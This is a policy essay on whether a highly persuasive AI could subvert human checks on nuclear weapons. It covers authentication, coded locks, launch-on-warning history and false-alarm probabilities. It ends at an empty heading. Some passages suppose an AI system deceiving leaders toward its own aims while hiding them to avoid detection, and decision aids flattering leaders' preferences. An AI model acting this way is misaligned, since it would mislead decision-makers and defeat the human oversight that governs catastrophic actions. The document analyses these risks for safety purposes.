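# Could a highly persuasive AI system subvert human checks in critical command systems?

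## The human checks on nuclear weapons and the question about persuasion

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, rules and equipment that a state's leaders use to direct its nuclear weapons. It has to ensure that the weapons work when an authorized person orders their use and never work otherwise, and these two demands often conflict. To meet the second demand, nuclear-armed states use checks such as coded locks, secret identification codes, staff screening and a rule against working alone. Designers intended most of these checks to stop thieves, disloyal or unstable insiders, and technical faults, not a machine that could persuade people. Language models can now change people's beliefs and choices in experiments, which raises the question of whether a highly persuasive AI system could overcome the human checks in the chain of command.

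Most of the public record on this subject is American, and American officials use two abbreviations that are easy to confuse. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) defines nuclear command and control (NC2) as the exercise of the president's authority over nuclear operations, which includes managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces afterwards. NC3 adds communications and refers to the means of doing all this, from satellites and command aircraft to procedures and staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of 250 separate systems. The difference matters here because a misleading briefing can impair decision-making, which is part of NC2, even when all the NC3 equipment works perfectly.

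### From warning to weapon

Cold War planners built the American system mainly to handle a large missile attack with little warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the launches, and ground radars then track the missiles. Under a practice called dual phenomenology, officers look for agreement between two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, because whatever fools a heat sensor is unlikely to fool a radar in the same way.

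If the staff who assess these reports judge them serious, they set up an emergency conference over secure lines with the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes an escalating series of these conferences. Participants weigh the warning data in the early ones, coordinate a response in later ones, and oversee the sending of orders in the last. Advisers describe the attack and the options to the president, who then decides.

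The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains that neither Congress nor the military has to agree, and neither can overrule the order. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, called the system "designed for speed and decisiveness." Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that, after the mechanical and administrative steps, the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose.

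To order a nuclear strike, the US president picks from prepared plans that a military aide carries in a briefcase (the "football") and proves their identity to the Pentagon with codes from a personal card (the "biscuit"). The Pentagon and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, turn the decision into a coded message to missile, submarine and bomber crews. The crews confirm that the message is genuine and act on it, and the locks on the weapons open. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) reports that in every known case, the leader's decision goes through a chain of people who are supposed to pass on a proper order and stop a launch that lacks one.

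Authentication is one of several checks along this route. It confirms that a message comes from its claimed sender and that nobody has altered it. The Pentagon authenticates the president, and the crews authenticate the message. Neither step tests whether the order is wise.

The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or critical component, or carrying out a critical step alone. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear weapons, adds that each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice when the other does something incorrect or unauthorized.

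Personnel reliability programs decide who may do this work. Candidates go through a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a file review and an interview, and supervisors keep observing them afterwards. Lin lists debt, crime, drug and alcohol problems and security violations among the grounds for removal. These are signs that someone may be disloyal, unstable or open to blackmail. Lin's list does not include being easy to fool, and a file review would probably not reveal it.

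A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a weapon from being armed without a code held by higher authority. Missile and submarine crews also need a code from outside before they can launch. So a crew persuaded to act on its own would still lack the code it needed to launch.

The president's advisers are a looser check. General Mark Milley, when chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. In a decision conference, he would help authenticate the order and make sure that the president was "fully informed". Officers may also question an order's legality under the laws of war, though the Congressional Research Service expects such questions to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

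### Argument, manipulation, deception and impersonation

Only some kinds of persuasion would subvert a human check. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does, and distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if these hold up to the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids or weakens that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is separate from persuasion because a threat restricts a person's choices without changing their mind.

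Manipulation does not require false statements. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), an earlier paper from which these definitions come, points out that playing on people's emotions can move them to act without leaving them mistaken about any fact. An adviser who keeps stressing that time is running out, or who flatters a leader's reputation for toughness, works in this way, and giving the leader better information would not counter it.

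Impersonation is deception about who is speaking. It differs from other kinds of deception because authentication is designed to stop it. Someone who imitates the president's voice still has to produce the president's codes. But if the real president repeats a false report, authentication won't detect that the report is false, because it only checks who is speaking.

Honest argument can do harm too. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person who follows good advice to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The advice was true and well reasoned, but it rested on incomplete knowledge. A crisis briefing containing only accurate reports could go wrong in the same way if it left out one that supported a different conclusion. El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that their distinction between rational persuasion and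 manipulation is hard to apply in practice, because most real attempts to persuade mix the two. The fitness coach in their example cites medical evidence and shames the client in the same session. Checking a briefing for false sentences would therefore catch only part of the problem.

### Unauthorized use and the genuine order obtained by deception

The official definitions show what the checks are for. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order binding the agency responsible for designing and building the warheads, defines "deliberate unauthorized use" as either of two results of a malevolent act: the theft of a nuclear explosive, or a detonation "not authorized by the National Command Authorities" (an older term for the president and the secretary of defense). The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) set the aim of preventing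 deliberate launch "except when directed by competent authority." Both definitions depend on who gave the order, regardless of whether that person had the facts right.

Suppose someone deceives the president about what is happening, and the president orders a strike as a result. The codes on the card are real, and the Pentagon correctly confirms the president's identity. Two officers at each post correctly agree that the message is genuine, and the locks open because the proper authority has released the codes. The order is genuine, though obtained by deception, so it passes nearly every check described above without any of them failing. Most of the machinery exists to prevent unauthorized use, which means use without a genuine order from the person entitled to give it.

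The designers had reasons for leaving this unaddressed. A lock cannot test whether a decision is sound, and if crews reconsidered the president's reasoning before each launch, the weapons would be unreliable in the one situation for which the state keeps them.

The direction of an attempt at persuasion therefore matters a great deal. An attempt aimed down the chain of command, at crews or guards, has to overcome codes that those people do not hold and partners who are watching them. If it succeeded anyway, the result would still be unauthorized use, even if the crew sincerely believed otherwise. An attempt aimed up the chain, at the president or the people who inform the president, faces weaker obstacles: independent sensors, advisers who may object, and the president's own judgment. Radar can contradict a false report of missiles in flight, but it cannot establish what a rival government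 intends, and an adviser who has read the same misleading reports as the president is not an independent check. Specialists call it correlated failure when several checks fail together because they share a cause.

Official standards reflect the same difference. For accidents, the Department of Energy requires that the chance of a premature detonation in normal conditions not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. It also requires at least two independent safeguards against each credible path to an unintended detonation during work on a weapon. The department's order sets no comparable limit on the chance that a president acts on false information, and none would be expected, since that risk is not a property of a warhead.

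The danger may lie partly, or even mainly, in decisions slower than the ten-minute one that accounts tend to focus on. Lin notes that analysts think a nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional one than to begin with a surprise attack, and in such a conflict leaders might deliberate for days or weeks. The United States has also never ruled out using nuclear weapons first. More time allows more checking but also more persuasion, and El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long exchanges with an AI system can shift a person's views in steps too small to notice.

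Governments have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The presidents of the United States and China agreed on the principle in November 2024, and Congress has declared that AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. These promises rule out handing the launch decision to a machine, but they do much less to prevent deception, because a deceived human is still in the loop. Lin gives the extreme case of an automated chain that runs from the sensors to a confident recommendation for the leader, who formally decides but has only the machine's output to go on.

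### Where machine persuasion could come from

The most familiar source is a human attacker who uses AI as a tool. Shanahan expects adversaries to try fabricated audio or video of leaders making statements in a crisis, and disinformation that language models tailor to particular targets, including the military's internal communications. Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat* summarises a similar warning by Erin Dumbacher in *Foreign Affairs* that convincing fakes could cause fatal mistakes at the moment of decision. Forgery has long been used in war, and AI changes its cost and quality, but the enemy is still a person or a state.

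An AI adviser can also mislead a leader without anyone intending it. A decision support system, meaning software that sorts information or recommends actions while a human formally decides, may simply be wrong. It may also favour what the leader already prefers, because its training rewarded answers that users liked. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own contrary evidence, makes these problems worse. Akbulut and colleagues reserve the term "deception" for deliberate acts, so El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulative output fits better, since it depends on how a text is likely to affect the reader and does not require intent. The result may be the same for a leader who acts on the advice, whether or not it was meant to mislead.

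The remaining possibility is an AI system that deceives people to further its own aims. The Sociable, a technology news site, summarises a report by the research organisation RAND on whether AI could cause human extinction, in which AI deception is one route to nuclear use. A system with that objective would need, among other things, to be able to persuade or deceive people into acting for it and to avoid detection. This is the most speculative of the three possibilities and the hardest to test for, since a system that hid its aims might give good advice for years whenever lying gained it nothing.

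An AI system could influence a launch decision without any leader deferring to it. An analyst several steps below could accept its summary and pass it up, and Shanahan fears that leaders will not know that AI shaped what they are reading. Sceptics think the worry is overblown, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no leader would let an AI system decide on a launch. It reports that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", and that autocrats are still less willing to give away power. This is a strong argument that leaders will not delegate the decision, but it does not address persuasion. The Pentagon's present priorities give Shanahan's fear some support. According to Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, nuclear operations are a lower priority than uses such as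 planning and intelligence analysis, which produce briefings.

There is little direct evidence on these questions. Governments keep current procedures secret. The rules for certifying American NC3 systems are classified, as Hays notes, and so are the Department of Energy's detailed requirements for controlling the use of weapons. It is not publicly known how any particular country uses AI in nuclear command, and no public test of an AI system against nuclear crews is known. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 people recruited through online crowd-work platforms, using questions about public policy, finance and health. The results differed enough between those topics that they can't be assumed to apply to missile crews. Public alert systems and company payment approvals rely on similar human checks, and far more is known about how those have failed.

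## The always/never tradeoff in weapon control

Nuclear weapons must always work when their use is properly ordered and never work otherwise. These requirements conflict because a check that stops a false order can also stop a real one. Nuclear specialists call this the always/never tradeoff. If the officers at a missile base could fire the missile themselves, an enemy would find it hard to prevent retaliation, but the officers could start a war. If they needed a code from the capital, an enemy who destroyed the capital might leave the missile useless.

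The problem's usual name, "always/never," comes from the political scientist Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, also used the term as the title of its documentary on the history of weapon safety. For Sandia, "never" means no detonation through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice.

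In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) explained the always/never tradeoff to the Senate and defined the "never" side as preventing accidental or unauthorized use. A genuine order obtained by deception therefore falls on the "always" side, and hardened communications and drilled crews would help carry it out.

### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver's 1992 book contrasts two ways of managing the tradeoff. Under assertive control, political leaders keep both the decision and the practical ability to use the weapons, by using locks and central codes and sometimes storing warheads apart from their missiles. Under delegative control, they give military commanders working weapons and trust them to wait for a proper order. Assertive control protects against a rogue or mistaken officer, but it responds more slowly, and an attack on the leadership could paralyse it. Delegative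 control survives such an attack, but it depends on the judgment and honesty of many more people.

When delegation was loosest, very little prevented the misuse of a weapon. Sandia's film, which the National Security Archive (2014) published in full, includes a recollection from West Germany in late 1960, when German fighter-bombers carried American nuclear bombs. A senior Los Alamos scientist advised an American soldier there to shoot at the bombs if he feared someone was about to misuse them.

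The political scientist Vipin Narang thinks the contrast is too simple. He argues in the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019) that every state has to give its forces the ability to launch at some point, so the useful question is when. Some states do it in peacetime, some early in a crisis and some only after fighting has begun. In a state that loosens control as tension rises, anyone who convinced the leaders that a crisis was getting worse could lead them to give more people usable weapons before ordering any attack.

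### Setting the threshold

Every check can fail by accepting something false or by rejecting something genuine. Suppose a crew had to reject any message that contained even one error. Forgeries would rarely succeed, but the crew would also reject a real order that interference had damaged. If the crew tolerated a few errors, more real orders would get through, but so would more forgeries. Given the same evidence, a stricter check lowers the chance of a wrongful launch only by raising the chance that the crew refuses a valid order.

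The best threshold for launching depends on how bad each error would be. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way, *W* the harm of launching when there is no attack, and *M* the extra harm of holding fire when there is one. Waiting is better when *W*(1 − *p*) > *Mp*, or equivalently when *p* < *W*/(*W* + *M*). The threshold is therefore 99% if a wrongful launch would be 99 times as bad as a missed response, and 50% if the two errors would be equally bad.

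Nobody can put reliable numbers on these harms, but the formula shows why vulnerable weapons are dangerous to their owner. If an enemy could destroy most of a country's missiles on the ground, waiting does more harm, so *M* rises and the threshold falls. Protecting the missiles lowers *M* and raises the threshold.

### Why tension makes false alarms dangerous

The chance that an alarm is true depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded, which statisticians call the prior probability. Consider a hypothetical warning system that detects 99% of attacks and sounds falsely on one peaceful day in 1,000. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that its alarm is true as 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the prior probability of an attack that day. The same alarm can therefore be very likely or very unlikely to be true, depending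 on *p*.

| | Calm day | Crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack before the alarm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| True alarms in a billion such days | 990 | 990,000 |
| False alarms in a billion such days | about 1,000,000 | 999,000 |
| Chance that the alarm is true | about 0.1% | about 50% |
| Chance if a second, independent system also sounds | about 50% | about 99.9% |

The equipment is equally good in both columns, and false alarms are no more frequent in the crisis. But an officer who assumes that an alarm is a fault will be right 999 times in 1,000 on a calm day and only about half the time in a crisis. In a crisis, staff may therefore see good grounds for war in a false alarm that they would have dismissed in a quiet month.

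The prior is also a human estimate, so persuasion can change it. Suppose the true chance of attack is one in a million, but misleading briefings have convinced the president that it is one in 1,000. Without any sensor tampering, the president would then think the alarm had an even chance of being real, when it is almost certainly false.

The last row of the table assumes that the two systems' errors are independent. If they always err together, the second alarm adds no information, and the chance of a real attack on a calm day stays at 0.1%. Cold War analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas called the chance that two different kinds of sensor would give matching false alarms "infinitesimal". The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that published their declassified report, says later analysts were less certain.

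The invented false-alarm rate is plausible. In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, reported that half of the initial reports from one type of early-warning radar were false. He expected a new warning satellite to produce perhaps one false alarm a year, which was nearly three times the rate in the example but still low enough to make the satellite look promising.

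### Advance permission to use nuclear weapons

In the 1950s American planners worried that a surprise attack might kill the president before anyone could give an order. President Eisenhower responded with predelegation, authorizing senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that in 1956 he allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States, and that he approved broader guidelines in 1957 and instructions to the main nuclear commanders in 1959. According to Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, up to seven commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

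Eisenhower himself tightened the wording of the instructions so that no commander would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", as Burr (2001) recounts in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. The permission lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. But it covered more than a nuclear attack on the United States. The commander in Europe could also use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces were overwhelming American troops in West Germany with conventional ones.

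Some of the presidents' advisers objected. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a major Russian military action and could not reach the White House might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force. Two years later the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. A skilled deceiver would try to create the same kind of false belief in a loyal officer. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that President Johnson approve updated instructions, and Johnson did. According to the National Security Archive, Johnson publicly denied during that year's election campaign that any such authority existed.

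*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes the standing orders for an attack in which the president died or disappeared. Until October 1968, they called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which was responsible, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, called this arrangement "dangerous," and Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended allowing a limited response against the country responsible.

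Feaver and Geers acknowledge that predelegation is cheap, keeps the response within the president's own instructions, and stops an enemy from disarming the country by killing one person. But it only works if the commander can act without any code or approval from above. Crews receiving the commander's order could not tell whether the conditions for it had been met. Predelegation therefore increases the number of people whose mistaken beliefs could lead to a launch that everyone below them would treat as authorized. The United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these permissions in 1976, and the public record does not show whether any remain.

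### The adoption of launch on warning

Predelegation dealt with the loss of the president, but an attack could also destroy American land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos that an enemy can target. Launch on warning dealt with that risk. It means launching the missiles in response to sensor reports, before any warhead has landed, so that the enemy's warheads would hit empty silos.

Records collected by the National Security Archive show officials objecting to launch on warning for two decades. Around 1960, National Security Council planners pointed out that the Air Force could recall a bomber but not a ballistic missile, and they considered it "essential" not to launch missiles on a false warning. According to a witness, McNamara told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office, "even if that required a force of 10,000 Minuteman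 ICBMs". He would rather pay for enough missiles for some to survive an attack than accept a lower threshold for launching them. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran official, said in 1970 that launching on warning in an intense crisis would be "inexcusably dangerous".

The military prepared to fire on warning before the argument was settled. In 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, concluded that firing on warning was the best military answer to one kind of Soviet attack, though politically unacceptable. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer from 1972 to 1974, recalled practising it a hundred times.

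Pentagon analysts were divided. A 1978 study found that the option might strengthen deterrence by making Soviet leaders less sure that a first strike would work. It also found that the president and every potential successor would have to know the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide very quickly. The analysts wrote that the president could decide within minutes but should not, as a matter of policy, have to do so.

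War planners nevertheless added the option to the national nuclear war plan on October 1, 1979, under the name "launch under attack". William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, wrote a memo asking that it be removed. He argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack, and that the planned strike would hit Soviet silos that were already empty. The memo probably went no further than his boss. A few weeks later the North American air defense command had one of the best-known false alarms of the Cold War.

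It is unclear whether launch on warning would have worked. A mid-1981 Pentagon report examined a scenario in which strikes on the command system came only three and a half minutes after the first sign of a submarine missile. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the orders in that time. President Reagan later directed that the United States would not rely on launch on warning "in an irrevocable manner", but he kept the possibility open to keep Soviet planners uncertain.

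### The deterrence case for "always"

The officials who accepted these risks were trying to prevent a nuclear war. Feaver told the Senate that an enemy has a powerful incentive to strike early in any crisis if it believes a well-planned first strike would leave a country unable to respond. He distinguished weapons that "fail safe" from weapons that "fail impotent". A force that an enemy can disable is unsafe because it makes the attack it is supposed to deter more likely.

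Making retaliation more reliable strengthens "always", but it can also support "never". A president who knows that the forces will survive an attack can wait for better information, while one who expects to lose them within minutes is under pressure to use them first. The same reasoning explains the appeal of sole authority. War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* opposes requiring several people to approve a launch, even though sole authority leaves the decision with a president who may be unstable.

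Deterrence depends on what the enemy believes, so an option can be useful even if nobody intends to use it. In 1975, analysts at the research organisation RAND recommended that the United States develop the ability to launch under attack, so that no adversary could count on destroying its missiles in their silos. They advised against announcing the policy or depending on it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) similarly argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

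This is a strong case for forces and communications that an enemy cannot destroy, but a weaker one for launching quickly. American submarines at sea would survive an attack on the silos, so a president who waited would lose missiles but could still retaliate. The Carter administration's targeting review called launch under attack an interim measure and no substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable. Countries with small arsenals and no reliable submarines have a harder choice. Narang observes in the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that some of them cannot risk a force that fails impotent.

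### Deception can cause either error

Most discussion of AI and nuclear weapons concerns a wrongful launch, but deception could also cause a wrongful refusal. An enemy preparing a real attack would benefit if the president took the warning for a fault, or if crews took a genuine order for a forgery. Likewise, in the Bayes example, leaders persuaded that the odds of an attack were one in a million, when they were really one in 1,000, would dismiss an alarm that had an even chance of being real. Convincing forgeries could have this effect without fooling anyone, because officers who know that good fakes exist have reason to doubt authentic messages.

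Stricter checks therefore carry their own risk. A rule that crews must stop and seek confirmation whenever they have doubts would make a forged order less likely to succeed, but it would also help an adversary who wanted to prevent a response and would only need to create doubt. A wrongful launch would be the worse error, because it could start a war that kills millions of people, while one crew's wrongful refusal would leave the rest of the force intact. That is a good reason to accept some loss of reliability, but a deception that reached many crews at once would do much more harm than one refusal.

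Controls can also become weaker when they are too strict. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which leaders impose procedures so restrictive that subordinates, to do their jobs, invent shortcuts that the leaders do not know about or fully understand. He told the Senate that past reviews had found problems in rules and people more often than in equipment. Shortcuts between colleagues usually rely on familiarity and trust, which are easier to imitate than a code.

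Only better evidence, or more time to examine it, reduces both errors at once. AI might help here. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that American early warning is already partly automated and that AI could improve how the system processes, verifies and presents information. Better processing and verification would help staff tell a real attack from a fault. Better presentation has risks as well as benefits, because a clearer and more confident display of the same uncertain data could make leaders surer without making them right more often.

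## Coded locks and authenticated orders

The coded lock seems to be the check on nuclear weapons least open to persuasion, because it only compares numbers. American officials adopted these locks, called permissive action links (PALs), because around 1960 very little stopped anyone near American weapons in Europe from using them, not because they had persuasion in mind.

### American weapons in Europe before the locks

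In the late 1950s the United States began supplying NATO allies with nuclear-capable missiles and aircraft. The allies operated them, while American detachments kept custody of the warheads. In early 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the storage sites and returned worried about how weak that custody was. Documents on the weapons in Turkey, collected by the National Security Archive (2019), show that the committee's staff warned the State Department that the leaders of an army coup might seize "inadequately protected weapons". The staff also said that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's military commander, had twice almost ordered the weapons out of the country during Turkey's 1960 coup. Norstad denied this and said that officers had only done a routine review of the evacuation plans.

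Some officials worried about error as well as theft. Henry Owen, a State Department planner, argued in 1959 against basing missiles in Turkey or West Germany, partly because an ally might fire them on "a mistaken judgment that Soviet attack impends". Owen was describing loyal officers who believed something false, and a deceiver would try to produce the same kind of belief. A lock would stop such officers if someone else held the code and did not share their belief.

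*NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memo to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961, reported a task force's preliminary view that the safeguards against accidental detonation and unfriendly seizure were adequate. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and McGeorge Bundy still held back further deliveries to the allies until plans for PALs were under way.

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

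The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), usually cited as National Security Action Memorandum 160, committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. President Kennedy attached a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, on what a lock could achieve.

Wiesner listed four possible aims, from the easiest technically to the hardest. The first was to stop a single "psychotic" from using a weapon. The second was to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, and the third was to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle. The fourth was to make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it. To achieve this, the weapon would have to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. Wiesner thought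 the available equipment would probably stop a lone psychotic and would deter troops from acting without orders.

*Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987), a study of how the locks came about, lists similar dangers: accidents, terrorists, allies, and battlefield commanders acting on their own. Neither list includes a president who acts on a false report.

Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, which would cost about $23 million. Wiesner expected the work to finish in August 1964. Most bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number, and some other weapons would get simpler combination locks as a stopgap. Wiesner answered the worry that rushed equipment might make the weapons less reliable by saying that the devices were too simple to cause much trouble. But a weapon would fail if its number never arrived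 from headquarters.

Wiesner wrote in the memo that any level of command could hold the code, even the American officer guarding the weapon. In an emergency, officials could also release it to that officer and "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today". This flexibility was meant to reassure, but it means the lock's protection depends on where leaders choose to keep the code, and other people can persuade them to move it.

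### Fourteen years to lock the tactical weapons

The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) put the European program ahead of other work. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963), however, postponed any decision about locks for the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, until a feasibility report was ready.

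Many senior officers disliked the locks. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the history of PALs, explained in a discussion on the blog Making Light that the generals saw a lock as one more part that could fail. They accepted the locks when they realized that locked weapons could be based much closer to the front. General Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command (SAC), complained in 1964 about the lack of trust in the military. According to Bellovin, Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* shows that Power worked quite successfully to delay the locks.

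The delay mattered in the summer of 1974, when Greece's military rulers staged a coup in Cyprus and Turkey invaded the island. Both countries were NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, assured the British foreign secretary that the weapons "had been secured". But James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, discovered during the quarrel that many tactical weapons, which were shorter-range and meant for the battlefield, still had no PALs. Some commanders in the region wanted to get hold of them. This account comes from Bellovin's history of the locks, which draws on a memoir by Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force.

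The Pentagon took two more years to finish fitting locks to the tactical weapons, fourteen years after Kennedy's order. Until then, the government had to plan for weapons that still had no locks. In August 1975, after Congress cut off military aid to Turkey and the Turks began closing American bases, Schlesinger told President Ford how he would avoid a "nasty incident" over the weapons there. Washington would tell the Turkish government that there had been a "mistake" and then remove them, the National Security Archive reports.

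Most long-range weapons got coded controls later. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, gave Bellovin rough dates: the early 1970s for bombers, about 1976 or 1977 for land-based missiles, and starting in 1997 for submarines.

### The dispute over the all-zero code

Blair is also the source of the best-known story about these locks, that the secret code for the Minuteman force was once eight zeros. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that Robert McNamara had locks installed on the missiles as defense secretary, but that SAC then "quietly decided to set the 'locks' to all zeros" because it worried more about a lock delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorized launch. He wrote that the crews' checklist included making sure that nobody had dialed in any digit but zero. When Blair told McNamara about this in January 2004, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely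 shocked and outraged".

Ten years later the House Armed Services Committee asked whether the story was true. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM". Blair quotes the reply with "enable or launch" in place of "enable".

Blair (2015) responded by restating the claim more precisely. Until 1977, he wrote, a panel in each underground launch center had to be set to eight zeros before the crew could fire, and the crews knew it. An unclassified Air Force manual from June 1973 gave eight zeros as the panel's normal setting, and its launch checklist did not mention an unlock code. Blair accused the Air Force of describing the later arrangement to Congress as if it had existed throughout the 1970s.

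The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. In its statement, the Air Force denies that anyone used such a code but does not say how the switches were set. Perhaps the zeros were only the panel's resting position, and the missiles had no secret code in those years. The story of a foolish password would then be wrong, but the missiles would have been no better protected, because the crews would still have needed only the order itself from higher authority.

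SAC's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, is the best evidence on this point. It describes a program to take the enabling code out of the launch centers and send it to the crews only as part of a launch order, so the crews almost certainly had the code before then. Bellovin also considers Blair credible and says that Schlosser confirmed the zeros with someone else.

Blair's accusation that the Air Force violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 order is weaker, because the order covered weapons assigned to NATO and did not apply to the Minuteman. Bellovin adds that the missile's lock was not strictly a PAL, since it was part of the launch system and was not built into the warhead.

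Blair gave two accounts of SAC's change of mind in 1977. In the first, it came straight after his own campaign to protect the missiles from terrorists. In the later one, SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. This meant longer hours, so SAC decided to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. That weakened the rule that crews act in pairs, and a code from outside made up for it. SAC therefore accepted a real lock when it cut its costs, much as the generals in Europe had accepted one when it let them move weapons forward.

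Safety alone had not convinced either group. People who care more about readiness than restraint can defeat a lock without breaking it, by setting it to a number everyone knows or keeping the code beside it. The civilians in charge may never find out, and McNamara did not find out for some forty years.

The same preference affected the advice presidents heard. Blair (2014), in a review of Schlosser's book, quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces in the last years of the Cold War. Butler said that planners had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first enemy warhead arrived. If Butler was right, the president, whose authority released the codes, was getting advice that favored launch decades before AI could have influenced it.

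### What a matching code proves

An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes two kinds of code used in nuclear command. Authentication codes show that the person giving an instruction is entitled to give it, and enabling codes unlock a missile or warhead.

Suppose the secret is a random six-digit number and the system shuts down after five wrong tries. There are a million possible numbers, so someone who knows nothing about the secret has a five-in-a-million chance of guessing it. An AI system with no inside knowledge would have the same chance, however clever or eloquent it was.

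Keeping the number secret is usually more important than making it harder to guess. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a forger has obtained the number through theft, bribery or a convincing telephone call. The forger's overall chance of success is slightly above one in 1,000, or about 200 times the chance from guessing alone. A twelve-digit number would make guessing hopeless, but the forger's chance would still be one in 1,000. This is why attackers of ordinary computer systems often use social engineering, which means getting past a security measure by deceiving or pressuring the people who operate it.

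A forger might also exploit a mathematical weakness, and AI systems have begun to find these. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a scheme for signing digital messages, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Nothing published connects these discoveries to nuclear codes, and they are a separate problem from persuasion. In the invented example, a mathematical weakness that ruled out 99% of the possible numbers would raise the guesser's chance to five in 10,000 without anyone being fooled, and the remedy would be a better code.

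A better code would not help if the person who legitimately holds it has been misled. When the president reads out the right code, and it has not leaked, the officer learns that the caller is the president but learns nothing about whether the president's reasons are true. A misled president is just as likely to read out the right code as a well-informed one, so by Bayes' theorem a match does not change the probability that the president has been misled. If that probability was 10% before the call, it is still 10% after the code matches.

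| Who sends the message | Chance that the code matches |
|---|---|
| A guesser with five tries | 5 in 1,000,000 |
| A forger who has obtained the secret | Almost certain |
| The president, correctly informed | Almost certain |
| The president, misled about the facts | Almost certain |
| An authorized operator who sends the wrong message | Almost certain |

### The false broadcast alert of 1971

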